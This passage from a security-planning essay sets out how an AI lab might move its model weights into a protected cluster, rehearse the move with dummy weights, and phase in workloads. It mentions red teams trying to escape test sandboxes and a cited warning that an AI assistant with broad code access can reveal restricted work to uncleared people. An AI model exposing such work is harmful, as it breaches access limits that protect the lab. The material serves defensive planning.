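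The main danger of a shared service is that it can fail for everyone at once. An attacker who controls the identity service controls every workload that trusts it. This is another reason to give the example cluster its own login service, which the red team should attack before anything else moves. The lab should also keep the first version small, with 66 people's accounts, one log store and one key service. A company-wide identity project could take years, and the weights would stay where they are in the meantime.

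### Rehearsing the move

Under an interim authorization to test, engineers can rehearse the move while researchers keep working on the old network. They would copy and load the dummy weights, revoke a key, and restore everything from a backup. They could also compare a public model's scores on the standard test programs in both places. If the model scores 61 percent on the old network and 48 percent on the new one, the engineers have probably broken something.

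Enough rehearsal might shorten the interruption to research during the real move from several weeks to a weekend, because staff could find missing software packages before 60 people are waiting for them.

The interim authorization shouldn't become a way to avoid the full one. Once the cluster seems to work, managers will be tempted to run one urgent test of the real model on it. The interim authorization letter should forbid real weights and expire on a fixed date, perhaps after eight weeks, so that the authorizing official doesn't have to argue about each request.

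After moving the weights to the new cluster, the lab could keep one encrypted backup offline, split the key between the authorizing official and the head of security, and delete all other copies outside the cluster. With an ordinary system, a lab would keep the old one running for a month in case the new one failed, but here that would leave the weights on a system that is easier to attack. If the new cluster failed, research would stop until both key holders agreed to restore the backup.

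### An order for the example cluster

With these constraints, the lab could proceed as follows:

1. Build the identity, logging and key services, and rehearse the move with dummy weights. Place orders for secure rooms and better chips in the same week.
2. Move the weights and keys, then delete every copy on the old network that nobody can justify.
3. Start the question-and-answer tests with safeguards reduced. Their programs rarely change, and they need neither tools nor much outside data.
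4. Add fine-tuning on hazardous data, so that each new set of weights is created and stays inside the enclave.
5. Add cyber tests with tools after a red team has tried and failed to get out of the sandboxes.
6. Add interpretability. Its researchers can practice on public models while they wait, but cyber testers need the real model because its abilities are what they want to measure.
7. Move the automated research agents, which should run outside the enclave and see only the files for their own project.
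8. Give large training runs a separate enclave and authorization when the hardware arrives.

Small experiments on public models can stay where they are, since the weights aren't secret. But an experiment that tests a valuable new idea should follow the lab's rules for protecting ideas, wherever it runs.

The second step leaves a gap because the training network has to keep its own copy of the model until the eighth step. The lab can't close this gap quickly, but it can give fewer people access to that network and delete old checkpoints. Otherwise a thief will steal the model from the training network instead of the new cluster.

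The later steps are the most open to change. A lab whose agents already do much of its research might move the agents fourth, because they would hold more of its ideas than any employee does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with broad access to a company's code can reveal restricted work to people who aren't cleared for it. Limiting what each agent can read would reduce that risk immediately, even if the agents don't move for another year.
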